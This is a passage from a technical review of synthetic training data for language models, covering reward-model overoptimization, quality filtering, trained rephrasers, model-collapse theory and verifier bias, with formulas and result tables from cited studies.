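K is the KL divergence allowed in selection, M is the number of comparisons behind the scorer, and p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The smaller of the two terms sets the bound. Once K exceeds roughly log(pM), stricter selection can't raise the bound, because the comparisons don't contain enough information to identify better responses.

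More comparisons raise the limit very slowly. Increasing pM from 1,000 to 1 million raises it by about 38%. To test this, the researchers treated the scores of a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward. They trained smaller reward models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and recorded the highest true reward that each could reach. This maximum was close to a constant plus a multiple of √(log M), with an R² between 0.947 and 0.992. For the smallest reward model, plain log M fitted about equally well, so the diminishing returns are better established than the exact formula. All the preference labels came from a model, and the researchers leave testing with human preferences to future work.

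Direct alignment methods, which train the student on preference pairs without a separate reward model, have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also describes these methods when win rates judged by GPT-4 replace true reward. Correcting for length did not prevent the decline in win rate and may have made it worse.

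### Stricter filters for web text

These experiments measure the quality of selected answers, but none of them trains a new student on a filtered dataset. Gao (2021) had done that a year earlier with web text, in *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data*. A classifier gave high scores to pages resembling OpenWebText2, a collection of web pages used as the trusted reference. Gao filtered the pages at six levels of strictness, discarding between 41% and 93% of documents, and trained a 1.3-billion-parameter student on each resulting dataset.

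Average accuracy over 13 tasks rose and then fell as filtering got stricter, and on almost every task the strictest filter did not produce the best student. A shortage of data can't explain these results, because the stricter filters drew on more raw text so that every training set was 40 GB. GPT-3's developers had used the same kind of filter and discarded about 98.7% of documents.

Gao attributes the decline to the regressional form of Goodhart's law, but that alone would only slow the improvement. His other explanation, that a strict filter removes good text unlike OpenWebText2, explains the decline better. To test it, he measured how much of each training set resembled a collection of books. The share stayed roughly constant until the filter discarded about 60% of documents, then dropped sharply. The share resembling medical abstracts fell earlier. In both cases, accuracy on a related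 task fell somewhat later than the share did.

Gao's evidence is limited because he trained one student per setting, the students scored close to chance on several tasks, and the best cutoff varied by task. He doesn't expect the thresholds to carry over to other classifiers. Filtering with DCLM's classifier discarded 90% of the pool and still improved the student, which supports that caution.

The best cutoff also depends on how long the model is trained. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) started with 670 million tokens of raw web text and five filtered versions of it, the strictest of which kept 2.1%. They trained models of different sizes on each version for as long as it helped. With little computing power, the unfiltered text gave the worst loss, but it eventually gave the best loss for models with at least 330 million parameters. A 15-million-parameter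 model trained on the unfiltered text never seemed likely to catch up with models of the same size trained on four of the five filtered versions.

In this experiment, filtering gave the student a better start but a higher final loss. Part of the reason is that filtering a fixed pool leaves less text to learn from. Large models also coped well with bad text. With enough training, a 330-million-parameter model did better when its data included added documents with their words in random order.

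Mohri and colleagues estimate that, for a pool of 240 trillion tokens, training on raw text would overtake training on text selected by one common filter at about 10³⁰ floating-point operations. That is roughly 2,000 times their estimate for the largest training runs so far, so the result is not a reason to stop filtering today. It also concerns text written mostly by people before 2023. A developer with a generator can replace discarded examples, though keeping only the top 1% means generating a hundred candidates for each example kept.

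### When keeping less data helps

Some well-known results seem to favour extreme selection. *Why Less is More (Sometimes)* (Dohmatob, Pezeshki and Askari-Hemmat, 2025) develops a theory of when such selection works. In its simple setting, a student learns a straight boundary between two classes of points. A generator labels the training points using its own, possibly wrong, boundary. If θ is the angle between the generator's boundary and the true one, the generator mislabels a share θ/π of the points. A pruner then keeps or discards points based on their distance from a third boundary.

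Points near the boundary are hard and those far from it are easy. When data is plentiful and the pruner is excellent, the best points to keep provably depend on the generator. The pruner should keep the hard points if the generator is also excellent, and the easy ones if the generator is poor.

In this model, the generator's errors are concentrated near the true boundary. A generator with cos θ = 0.9 mislabels 14% of all points, but it mislabels 42% of those 0.1 standard deviations from the boundary and only 2% of those 1 standard deviation away. A pruner that keeps hard points would therefore fill the dataset with the generator's mistakes, unless it could also recognise wrong labels.

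The researchers simulated strong and poor generators with small and large amounts of data, using a pruner that kept hard points. Discarding data helped only when the generator was strong and data was abundant. In the other three cases, the student did best with all the data. An experiment with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, agreed with the theory's prediction about which points to keep. Keeping easy images worked better when the model that labelled the student's data had trained on 160,000 images, while keeping hard images worked better when it had trained on 1.2 million.

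The theory explains results in mathematical reasoning less convincingly. On AIME 2024, a competition test, a model trained on 1,000 selected examples scored 56.7%, and one trained on the full 59,000 scored 53.3%. The test has 30 questions, so the difference is one question. On the hardest questions, larger training sets mostly did better, and scores rose from 28.4% with 1,000 examples to 64.9% with a million. Dohmatob and colleagues explain the contrast by treating the model being fine-tuned as the generator, which is strong on most questions and weak on hard ones. But they also note that another model, such as DeepSeek's R1, wrote the answers in such datasets, so their theory fits this case only loosely.

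The theory still suggests that keeping only difficult synthetic examples makes sense if the generator usually gets them right. A developer can check this on a sample before discarding the easy ones.

### Training a rephraser on a quality score

Developers can also train the generator to raise a quality score, which applies more pressure than filtering its output. *RePro* (Yu and Xiong, 2026) did this with small models that rephrase web pages. DataMan, a model that rates text on 13 criteria, gave each page an overall score of up to 5. The quality reward was the rephrased page's score minus the original's.

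To stop the rephraser from producing whatever DataMan scored highly, Yu and Xiong added three faithfulness rewards. The rephraser earned them by staying close to the original page in meaning, keeping its structure, and writing no more than 1.25 times its length. The combined reward gave DataMan a weight of 3 and each faithfulness reward a weight of 1.

They then used a 4-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model to rephrase a pool of 72 billion tokens and kept the 7.2 billion that DCLM's classifier scored highest. They mixed these with the 7.2 billion highest-rated tokens of original text and trained a 400-million-parameter student on the mix. The table gives the student's average accuracy over 22 tasks, on a scale where 0 means guessing and 1 means perfect.

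| Training data | Average result |
|---|---|
| Original text only, 7.2 billion tokens | 0.190 |
| Original text only, 14.4 billion tokens | 0.189 |
| Half rephrased, rephraser without extra training | 0.198 |
| Half rephrased, rephraser trained on quality alone | 0.195 |
| Half rephrased, rephraser trained on quality and faithfulness | 0.217 |

Training the rephraser on the quality score alone gave a slightly worse student than leaving the rephraser untrained. The difference is small enough to be noise, but raising the score clearly brought no benefit. During that training, the DataMan reward quickly reached a high level while all three faithfulness measures dropped. The rephrased text had also passed DCLM's classifier, so a second quality score did not detect the problem.

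Even with the faithfulness rewards, the share of pages with DataMan's top quality score rose from 20% to 60%, compared with 25% for the untrained rephraser. The rewards therefore worked by limiting how the rephraser could raise the score, not by keeping the score low.

The faithfulness rewards are imperfect scores too. Yu and Xiong point out that a rephraser trained on them alone would learn to copy its input. They work here because they oppose the quality reward, so an output that exploits one reward tends to lose points on another. Yu and Xiong measured how removing single faithfulness rewards changed the text, but they trained students only with all three or none, so it is unclear which of them mattered for the student.

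Rephrased text helped larger students less. With a 1-billion-parameter rephraser, the gain over original text alone was 14.5% for a 400-million-parameter student and 3.7% for a 2.8-billion-parameter one. Extending the larger student's training from 55.9 to 84.7 billion tokens raised its gain to 4.7%, with no sign of a ceiling in that range. But by then the student trained only on original text had gone through its 14.4 billion tokens almost six times, while the student with rephrased text had twice as much text and had gone through it about three times. Some of the increase may come from this difference in repetition rather than from the quality of the rephrased pages.

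## How does lost variety set a limit that more data cannot lift?

A dataset can consist entirely of correct, well-written examples and still lack certain facts, skills or phrasings. Scoring each example separately can't reveal these gaps.

Refusals are a simple example. If every question in a synthetic dataset has a confident, correct answer, the student model never learns how to respond to a question that has none. SYNTH, the corpus that *It's All Training* introduces, reserves 20% of its queries for refusals, corrections and hedged answers to prevent this.

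SYNTH is missing some facts, however. Its text comes mainly from 58,698 Wikipedia articles, and the generator wrote about 100 queries for each passage it received. It received every section of the 10,000 most important articles, but only the opening summary of the next 40,000. Writing more queries, however many, would not add facts from the body of those 40,000 articles.

An outside annotation model rated SYNTH well above open web corpora for educational value and signs of reasoning. But models trained on it did much worse than Qwen3-0.6B on tests where broad web knowledge helps, such as ARC-Challenge. *It's All Training* attributes this to the limited set of source articles, though Qwen3 had also trained on far more tokens.

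### How missing items become a floor

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *A Tale of Tails*, calculate how a gap of this kind limits a student. They treat knowledge as a list of separate items, such as facts, ranked from the commonest to the rarest. The item at rank i comes up in real use with probability

p_i ∝ i^(−β), with β > 1

Word frequencies roughly follow this pattern, with a few very common words and a long tail of rare ones. The student is a pure memoriser. It gets an item right if the item appeared at least once in its training data, and wrong otherwise. The probability that item i never appears in T examples is (1 − p_i)^T, so the expected error is

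error = Σ p_i (1 − p_i)^T

The student has probably seen item i if p_i is larger than 1/T, which holds for roughly the first T^(1/β) items. Items beyond rank m have a combined probability of about m^(−(β−1)), so setting m = T^(1/β) gives an error of about T^(−c), where c = (β − 1)/β. With real data, the error therefore keeps falling as T grows.

Now suppose that a generator covers only the k commonest items and gets all of them right. The student always fails on the rest, which adds their combined probability to the error:

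error ≈ T^(−c) + k^(−(β−1))

This has the same form as the loss curve L(D) = E + A·D^(−α), with k^(−(β−1)) in place of the floor E. Adding examples shrinks only the T^(−c) term. The two terms are equal when T = k^β, and beyond that point extra data helps little.

If β = 1.5 and k = 10,000, then, ignoring constants, the floor is 10,000^(−0.5) = 0.01, or 1%, and the student approaches it at 10,000^1.5 = 1 million examples. The errors in the table come from the full sums, which include the constants and put the floor at 0.77%.

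| Training examples | Error with complete data | Error with only the 10,000 commonest items |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 4.4% | 4.4% |
| 100,000 | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 1 million | 0.94% | 1.01% |
| 10 million | 0.44% | 0.77% |
| 100 million | 0.20% | 0.77% |
| 1 billion | 0.09% | 0.77% |

Every example in the incomplete dataset is correct, so a perfect verifier would accept all of them. With up to 100,000 examples, students trained on the two datasets are also equally good. Halving the floor would require a generator that covers four times as many items.

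A real student can sometimes work out an unseen item from related ones, so the calculation suits isolated facts better than skills with a shared structure. In this theory, a larger student doesn't remove the floor. When Dohmatob and colleagues limited the student's memory, the error gained a third term that shrinks as the memory grows, while the term for the missing items stayed the same.

### How sampling and filtering remove rare items

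A generator loses rare items even if developers sample from it without any restriction, because it learned from a finite amount of data itself. If it trained on T₀ real examples, it covers roughly the first T₀^(1/β) items, and the student's error becomes

error ≈ T^(−c) + T₀^(−c)

With β = 1.5, a generator trained on a million real examples covers about 10,000 items. A student trained on a billion of its outputs then does little better than one trained directly on the original million. The error floor starts much lower when the generator was trained on trillions of tokens, but sampling settings can raise it again.

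Top-p sampling is one such setting. At each step, the generator samples only from the fewest most probable next tokens whose probabilities add up to p. If a single draw decided which item to write about, a setting of 0.95 would exclude the rarest items that make up about 5% of real use. Text involves many draws, and a token that is improbable in one context may be likely in another, so the loss is less abrupt. In a simulation by Dohmatob and colleagues, cutting off improbable tokens made whole sequences with rare content scarcer, much as a low temperature does.

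Temperature changes the probabilities without setting any of them to zero. The generator raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. At τ = 0.7, a word that was 50 times less likely than its main alternative becomes about 270 times less likely. Item frequencies change from i^(−β) to i^(−β′), where β′ = β/τ, and the student's error becomes

error ≈ T^(−(β−1)/β′)

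*A Tale of Tails* describes β′ as smaller than β, but by this formula learning slows only if β′ is larger, as it is at temperatures below 1. With β = 1.5 and τ = 0.7, the error keeps falling as data is added, but reducing it to a tenth takes about 19,000 times as much data instead of 1,000 times.

The formula from Dohmatob and colleagues extends to score filtering, which they did not study. If a filter accepts examples of item i with probability a_i, the item's frequency in the filtered data is proportional to p_i·a_i. An item accepted one time in a hundred needs roughly a hundred times as many candidates to appear in the student's training data. More candidates cannot help with items the filter always rejects, and the combined frequency of those items in real use is the error floor.

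The rejected items needn't be rare. They could be hedged answers that reward models give low scores, or maths problems that a weaker checking model can't solve. Rejecting either kind raises the dataset's average score.

### Synthetic arithmetic starts well and then stalls

Dohmatob and colleagues tested the theory on small transformers that learned to find the greatest common divisor of two integers. For random pairs, the probability that the answer is k falls as 1/k², so large divisors are rare. They trained generators on about 300 million correct examples, with the integers written in one of six number bases, then used each generator's answers to train new students of the same design.

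The table shows how many divisors up to 100 each model could identify correctly.

| Number base | Generator | Synthetic data, 90 million examples | Correct data, 90 million | Synthetic data, 1 billion | Correct data, 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13 | 13 | 13 | 13 | 31 |
| 420 | 38 | 38 | 35 | 38 | 40 |
| 1000 | 22 | 22 | 14 | 22 | 33 |
| 2017 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 9 |
| 2023 | 16 | 11 | 6 | 16 | 32 |
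| 4913 | 17 | 7 | 7 | 17 | 31 |

The students trained on synthetic data were level or ahead in every base at 90 million examples, but behind in all of them at a billion. Even then, none had learned more divisors than its generator. The researchers think the synthetic data gave a cleaner signal at first because the generator had removed the hard cases.

The synthetic data also contained wrong answers. When a generator hadn't learned a divisor, it gave the largest one it had learned that divides the correct answer. For 140 and 210, for example, it gave 10 instead of 70. Generators answered between 85% and 97% of random pairs correctly. A verifier could have removed the wrong answers, but the filtered data would still have contained no pair with the answer 70.

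The researchers then fine-tuned Llama 2, with 7 billion parameters, on Wikipedia text cut into about 2.2 million passages of 128 tokens. They gave the fine-tuned model the first 96 tokens of each passage and had it generate the last 32, with top-p and temperature both set to 0.9. They trained a fresh copy of Llama 2 on these endings, then trained the next copy on the endings that one generated.

Adding more synthetic endings still helped in the first generation, but it helped much less in the second. The experiment is closer to practice than the arithmetic is, but the researchers updated only 0.062% of the model's parameters and did not filter the endings. The generator and student were also copies of the same model, so the student had no stronger model to learn from.

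### What mix-in data restores

Original text can supply the missing items. If a share π of the T training examples is real and the rest covers only the k commonest items, the error is about

error ≈ Σ_{i≤k} p_i e^(−p_i T) + Σ_{i>k} p_i e^(−π p_i T)

The student learns common items from all T examples but rare ones only from the πT real examples. Its error falls to the floor and stays there until T reaches about k^β/π, then falls again at about the rate the real examples alone would produce.

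In the example with β = 1.5 and k = 10,000, when 2% of the examples are real, the student's error stays near the floor as the dataset grows from about 1 million to about 50 million examples. At a billion examples the error is 0.35%, the same as for a student trained only on the 20 million real ones, so the 980 million synthetic examples no longer help. Synthetic examples do help when real data is scarce. A student with only 10,000 real examples has an error of 4.4%, and adding a million synthetic ones lowers it to about 1%.

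The arithmetic students behaved much as the theory predicts. With numbers in base 1000, all ten students trained on correct data learned a divisor that the generator had not learned. When synthetic examples made up 27% of the data, five of ten did, and at 50% only two did. At 73%, none did in any of the three bases tested. The researchers stopped most of these runs after about 3 billion examples, so they can't tell whether the students at 73% had reached a permanent limit or were still on a long plateau. In the Llama 2 experiment, including 2% original text greatly reduced the decline.

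Developers could also collect only the rare items. *A Tale of Tails* reports that this removes the floor if the collection begins almost exactly where the generator's coverage ends. In a finite case, a collection that begins deeper in the tail can still lower the floor, although the paper calls it worthless. If the generator covers 10,000 items and the collection begins at item 20,000, the floor falls from 0.77% to 0.22%, because only the items in between are still missing.

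The theory is less favourable to mixing real and synthetic text when a prompt has several acceptable continuations, as most prompts do. Suppose a phrase occurs in 4% of real cases and never in synthetic text. A student model trained on equal parts of both will learn to use it in 2% of cases, and more of the same mixture won't bring that back up to 4%.

### Does a small share of synthetic data cap a model?

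*Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024) reports that the same error in learned probabilities can stop a model from improving as its training set grows, even when only 1% of the data is synthetic. The paper proves this for linear regression, where a model predicts a number from a weighted sum of inputs. Real answers follow one set of weights, w₁, and synthetic answers follow another, w₂.

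With plenty of data, a student trained on a mixture with a synthetic share p learns roughly the average (1 − p)w₁ + p·w₂. Its weights are off by p(w₂ − w₁), and since the error is squared, the extra error is

extra error ≈ p² × (average squared gap between real and synthetic answers)

No amount of data removes this term unless the synthetic share p shrinks towards zero. With 1% synthetic data, the term is a ten-thousandth of what purely synthetic data would cause, and with 50% it is a quarter. The proof therefore shows that a floor exists, but the floor may be too low to matter when the synthetic share is small.

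"Synthetic" in this proof means any data whose distribution differs from the test data, so the result would apply equally to human-written text from the wrong source. The linear student also has to fit one set of weights to all its training data, but a language model may be able to recognise synthetic text by its style and learn it separately from real text. The floor would then be lower than the formula implies.

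The theory also predicts that a substantial difference between synthetic and real data usually harms larger models more. Beyond a certain model size relative to the dataset, further increases in size can reduce this harm but not eliminate it.

### The dispute over model collapse

Model collapse in its original sense builds up over repeated rounds of training. Dohmatob, Feng and Kempe (2024), in *Model Collapse Demystified*, show that in linear regression the error grows in proportion to the number of rounds if each round's data replaces the previous round's. *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024) finds that collapse always occurs in a simple statistical model if all the training data is synthetic.

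Critics reply that developers rarely throw away their real data. Estimating an average shows how much this matters. Suppose that each generation estimates an average from N samples, which adds a random error with variance v, and that the next generation draws its samples around the new estimate. If each batch replaces the last, the errors add up, and the variance after n generations is n·v. If the developer keeps every batch, including the original real one, the n-th batch is only 1/n of the data and shifts the estimate by 1/n as much. The variance is then

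v(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

which never exceeds about 1.64v. After 100 generations, replacing the data gives a variance of 100v, while keeping it gives about 1.63v.

Keeping the real data therefore stops the error from growing without bound in this example, but the estimate never gets better than it was with the first real batch alone. Part of the dispute comes from using "collapse" for both outcomes. A process with bounded error has avoided collapse in the original sense, but *Strong Model Collapse* also uses the term for a model that stops improving with more data.

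Fresh real data brings in new information. According to *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025), earlier work showed that adding it regularly prevents collapse. The paper treats repeated training as a random walk and analyzes how fast the sample must grow from one generation to the next to keep the walk from drifting away. The sample must grow faster if the estimates are biased. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) cites a proof that a high enough proportion of real data is critical for stability. Another possible safeguard is to check each generation with a verifier, as in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025).

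### Rephrased pages and invented textbooks

Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) ran the largest test of a single round in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, training over 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens. A 7-billion-parameter Mistral model rewrote web pages as Wikipedia-style articles or as questions and answers, and wrote textbooks. The researchers measured the trained models' loss on Wikipedia text and 14 other collections of English text, including books, medical papers and legal documents.

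Kang and colleagues found that training on rephrased text alone was no better than training on unfiltered web text. At larger data budgets, however, a mixture of one third rephrased text and two thirds web text reached the same loss as web text alone with a fifth to a tenth of the data. In a finer search with about 400 models, the best share of Wikipedia-style text was consistently close to 30%. They found no sign that rephrased text would degrade the model at foreseeable scales, which is evidence against the view that all synthetic data is harmful.

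Students trained only on textbooks did worse, with a notably higher loss, and so did students trained on two thirds textbooks and one third web text. A mixture with only one third textbooks overtook web text after about 20 billion tokens. Kang and colleagues describe the textbook results as consistent with model collapse.

However, their measurements give only weak support for a ceiling. A ceiling should hurt most when data is plentiful, but the textbook mixtures did worst when data was scarce. The researchers also fitted a loss curve to each dataset and estimated that loss would level off lower with textbooks alone than with web text alone. This doesn't prove that textbooks are safe, because the estimate extrapolates to infinite data and infinitely large models, and the unfiltered web pages used for comparison contained plenty of junk. The experiments clearly show that these textbooks were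 poor training data on their own, but not that they would limit how good a model trained on them could get.

The generator's input probably explains much of the difference. To rephrase a page, the generator read up to 2,000 tokens of it and restated them. In one published sample, it turned a page selling a cooling part for a Porsche into a tidy article that kept the model years, the performance figures and the two-week wait for a black finish. The rare facts came from the page, so the generator mainly had to avoid dropping them.

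For a textbook, the generator first turned a page into an outline for ten chapters, then wrote each chapter from the outline alone. One outline, about a baseball team's spring training, has a chapter on injuries but names no player. The generator had to fill in such details from what it retained from its own training, so these chapters can contain only what it retained and is likely to write. In the theory's terms, the source pages largely determine k for rephrased text, while what the generator retained determines it for textbooks.

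No experiment has isolated this cause, since the textbooks also differed from the rephrased pages in style and purpose. Vocabulary alone doesn't explain the results, because web text had the widest range of words and the word frequencies closest to the test sets, yet it did not produce the best students. Synthetic text did use a slightly narrower range of words than web text, and students had a higher loss on words that were rare in their training data, such as the Danish "hvor".

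*BeyondWeb* (2025), a paper from DatologyAI, compares similar types of data using benchmarks. The company sells data curation, and BeyondWeb is part of its product. The synthetic datasets in the table made up 40% of the training data, and ordinary web text from RedPajama made up the rest. Cosmopedia consists of textbooks, blog posts and stories that a model wrote from topic prompts.

| Synthetic data | 1B student, 1 trillion tokens | 3B student, 180 billion tokens |
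|---|---|---|
| None (web text only) | 50.7 | 53.5 |
| Cosmopedia | 52.2 | 55.8 |
| Pages rephrased as questions and answers | 52.5 | 55.3 |
| Nemotron-CC, high-quality synthetic part | 54.3 | 58.8 |
| BeyondWeb | 57.4 | 60.8 |

Cosmopedia improved on web text in both runs, so text written from a generator's memory can help when most of the mixture is original. It scored higher than the question-and-answer data in the shorter run and slightly lower in the longer one. Cosmopedia has only about 27 billion tokens, so the longer run repeated it about 15 times and the shorter one fewer than three. Limited variety would produce this pattern, but the students differ in size and the gaps between the two datasets are half a point or less.

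DatologyAI concludes that varied ways of generating text are critical for continued gains over trillions of tokens. It also reports that having a model continue web pages was little better than repeating the pages, while text designed to fill gaps in the web helped much more. We can't tell from the table how much variety contributed to BeyondWeb's lead, because BeyondWeb also started from better source pages than the question-and-answer data did. Niklaus and colleagues found no clear benefit from combining prompts or generators, but their runs used only 21 billion tokens. Both results would fit the theory, in which missing items make almost no difference until the student has learned the common ones.

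## Can a model trained on filtered data surpass the filter?

A filter can't supply what the generator never produces, but it can make a dataset better than the generator's average output. The size of the improvement depends on how differently the filter treats good and bad examples. Suppose a generator gets a share e of its answers wrong, and the filter accepts a share t of the right answers and a share f of the wrong ones. The share of accepted answers that are right is then

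(1 − e)·t / [(1 − e)·t + e·f]

If the generator is right 40% of the time, a filter that accepts 90% of right answers (t = 0.9) and 30% of wrong ones (f = 0.3) produces a dataset that is 67% right. If t and f are equal, the dataset stays at 40% no matter how much the filter rejects. A filter may also catch only some kinds of error. If it catches most arithmetic slips but accepts every answer that misreads the question, misreadings make up a larger share of the filtered data than of the original.

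A student can therefore surpass its generator. Whether it can also surpass the filter depends largely on whether the filter's errors cancel out or are all in the same direction.

### Retraining ends at the verifier's centre

In *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, Yi, Liu and colleagues analyse a verifier whose errors all point the same way. Their model is a linear regression, in which the weighted sum xᵀθ predicts a number y from inputs x. The true weights are θ*. A first model estimates them from real data, and each later round has three steps:

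1. The current model generates an answer y for each input, with random noise added.
2. The verifier accepts the pair if |y − xᵀθ_c| ≤ r‖x‖ + σ_c, and otherwise rejects it.
3. A new model learns from the accepted pairs alone.

The weights θ_c are the verifier's centre, r sets its tolerance, ‖x‖ is the length of the input vector, and σ_c allows for noise. The true weights θ* lie within r of θ_c, so the verifier is roughly right. Its bias is the distance between the two.

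Filtering has two effects, which are easiest to see when the model estimates a single average. The verifier removes extreme values, which makes the new estimate less variable, but it also pulls the estimate towards its centre. With n₀ real observations of standard deviation σ, the first estimate has an expected squared error of σ²/n₀. After one round with plentiful synthetic data, this becomes approximately

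σ²·(m₁² + m₂²/n₀)

Here m₁ is the pull caused by the verifier's bias, and m₂, which is always below 1, measures how much variation remains.

Suppose the true average is 1.00, the verifier's centre is 0.90, σ is 1, and the verifier accepts values within 1 of its centre. Then m₁ is −0.07 and m₂ is 0.29. One round of filtering lowers the squared error from 0.010 to 0.006 with 100 real observations, but raises it from 0.001 to 0.005 with 1,000. Filtering with this verifier reduces the error only if the developer has fewer than about 180 real observations.

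Over many rounds, the pull toward θ_c dominates. Yi and colleagues prove that each round shrinks the model's expected distance to θ_c by at least a constant factor, apart from random noise. If the number of accepted examples grows without limit, the noise disappears and the model converges to θ_c. A stricter verifier makes the model converge to the same point faster.

The next table continues the example, with so much synthetic data that chance does not affect the results. The strict verifier accepts values within 1 of 0.90, and the lenient one accepts values within 2.

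| Round | Start 0.60, strict | Start 0.60, lenient | Start 0.95, strict | Start 0.95, lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0.950 | 0.950 |
| 1 | 0.813 | 0.670 | 0.915 | 0.939 |
| 2 | 0.875 | 0.722 | 0.904 | 0.930 |
| 5 | 0.899 | 0.818 | 0.900 | 0.914 |
| 10 | 0.900 | 0.877 | 0.900 | 0.904 |

The weaker model's error falls from 0.40 towards 0.10, while the better model's error doubles from 0.05 to 0.10. Early results can also mislead. A model that starts at 1.20 under the strict rule reaches 0.99 after one round, almost exactly the true value, but falls to 0.93 after two.

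Whether strictness affects only speed depends on the shape of the acceptance rule. This verifier accepts values on both sides of a fixed centre, and changing the tolerance doesn't move that centre. A rule with only one bound has no centre, and Yi and colleagues prove that the estimate then drifts without limit. Many quality filters have only a lower cutoff, so their strictness may not be harmless in the long run.

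### Handwritten digits and news summaries

The researchers tested the theory with an image generator trained on only 500 pictures from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. In each round, a classifier estimated how likely each synthetic picture was to be real, and the next generator trained on the top 10% for each digit. They measured quality with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the statistics of synthetic and real images. A lower FID indicates a better generator.

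After 40 rounds, the best filtered model reached an FID of 21.17, against 17.56 for a model trained on all 60,000 real images. Unfiltered retraining made the images much worse. The strongest classifier had trained on the 60,000 real images, so filtering with it gave the generator information it had never seen directly. With weaker classifiers, the improvement stopped earlier or reversed. When the generator had already trained on all 60,000 images, filtering did not improve its FID but kept it from getting worse.

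Another measure, the negative evidence lower bound, gives better evidence of a ceiling. This loss measures how poorly the generator accounts for real test images. It improved for about 10 to 15 rounds, then got worse and ended near 111, compared with 92.12 for the model trained on all the real images. The researchers tried adding 5,000, 30,000 or 50,000 synthetic images per round. Adding 50,000 rather than 5,000 made the early gains faster, but all three schedules ended at about the same loss.

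FID kept improving while this loss worsened, because the classifier favoured sharp, realistic digits and rejected kinds of digits that were harder to draw. A developer who tracked only FID would have missed the decline. The 500 starting images also limited variety, so the verifier may not explain the whole gap.

For text, Yi and colleagues fine-tuned SmolLM2-135M, a 135-million-parameter model, on an eighth of the news-summarisation dataset XSUM. The model then wrote summaries for the training articles, and the filter kept the 12.5% with the highest ROUGE-1 scores, which measure word overlap with the human-written summaries. Over 15 rounds, the ROUGE-1 score of the model trained on filtered summaries rose and then levelled off, while the score of the model trained on unfiltered summaries fluctuated around its starting value. This shows that filtering can help a language model, but it is a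 weak test of verifier bias because the filter relied on human-written summaries that a developer could have used for training directly.

### Why other proofs reach different conclusions

Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, study filtering by preference, where no true answer exists. A judge sees K outputs and picks one, with a probability proportional to e^r for an output with reward r. The next model trains only on the picks. If K is very large, the probability of an output x after t rounds is

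p_t(x) ∝ p₀(x)·e^(t·r(x))

The average of e^r, where r is the reward, rises until the model produces only outputs with the highest reward the first model could reach. The variation in reward falls to zero, and the outputs can then differ only in ways that don't change their reward.

A mild preference has a large effect when it compounds over repeated rounds of training. Suppose half of a model's answers are in style A and half in style B, and judges prefer A in 62% of pairs, which corresponds to a reward lead of half a point. By the formula, style B's share falls to 0.7% after ten rounds. If half the training data in every round came from the original distribution, B's share would settle at about 39%. The researchers prove more generally that mixing in reference data keeps the model within a bounded distance of that data while still raising its reward.

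Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, reach a more hopeful result. They consider a single round of training in which every example has one of two labels and the supply of examples is unlimited. The student learns the best possible boundary if right labels outnumber wrong ones among the accepted examples, which happens when (1 − e)·t > e·f, or

e < t / (t + f)

With t = 0.9 and f = 0.3, the threshold is 0.75. A generator that mislabels 70% of its examples can therefore produce a perfect student, even though the verifier accepts many errors. Above the threshold, the student learns the opposite of every label.

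The three conclusions are compatible because the problems differ.

| Work | How the filter selects | Training | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yi and colleagues | Accepts numerical answers near a fixed centre | Repeated | The model converges to the centre, including its bias |
| Ferbach and colleagues | Favours outputs with a high reward | Repeated | Reward reaches its maximum and lower-reward outputs disappear |
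| Feng and colleagues | Accepts right labels more often than wrong ones | One round, unlimited data | The student is optimal if most accepted labels are right |

A majority of correct labels is enough in the last case because the errors are spread out and the student can average over them, which it can't do with an error that shifts every accepted answer in the same direction. Most accepted answers in one subject could also be wrong without the overall acceptance rate revealing it, and a flexible student would learn those wrong answers.

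Simulations with limited data gave less favourable results than the proof. When the verifier's boundary was 15 degrees from the true one, students trained on about 10,000 accepted examples did better than students trained on more. This is closer to the early improvement and later decline that Yi and colleagues predict.

### Good answers that the generator can't pick out

Feng and colleagues also trained a small transformer to compute the eigenvalues of 5×5 matrices, a task where a program can measure the error of every answer. The model's single best guess was within 1% of the truth for 20.2% of matrices. When it produced 50 candidates, at least one was that accurate for 60.4% of matrices. The candidate with the highest probability was that accurate for only 19.2%, so the model's own probabilities were a poor way to select the good answers it had produced.

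A student trained on 10 million unfiltered answers did worse than the generator. Selecting answers with an exact checker nearly doubled the accuracy. The researchers then made the checker accept some wrong answers at random, and students still beat the generator until the checker accepted roughly half of the wrong answers. The theory implies a stricter limit, since the generator was wrong about 80% of the time. However, a wrong eigenvalue can be close to the correct one, and a close answer may teach a student more than a reversed label does.

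A stronger model isn't necessarily a better verifier. In a test on news summaries, the researchers used a Llama 3 model to select summaries written by Llama 2. Llama 3 wrote better summaries than Llama 2, but students trained on its selections did no better than students trained on random ones. Selecting by Llama 2's own probabilities worked better. However, this method tended to keep easy articles and drew on a larger pool of articles than the generator had trained on, so the gain doesn't show that Llama 2 could detect its own mistakes.

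Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measure this ability directly. If J(f) is the average quality of a generator's answers, the generation–verification gap is

gap(f, g) = J(f after filtering by g) − J(f)

where f is the generator and g the verifier. A generator whose accuracy rises from 40% to 55% after filtering has a gap of 15 points. Self-improvement, in which f and g are the same model, needs answers that vary in quality, a verifier that can tell them apart, and a training step that reproduces the filtered distribution.

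The researchers sampled 128 answers to each problem in two mathematics tests and had models grade them. Small models, including a Qwen 2 model with 500 million parameters, had a gap of zero or less with almost every grading method, even though they solved some of the problems. With some grading methods, the gap as a share of the possible improvement grew steadily with pretraining compute. But repeated self-improvement reduced the gap to zero within a few rounds, whatever the model's size, leaving the model nothing more to learn from its own judgements. The variety of answers also fell.

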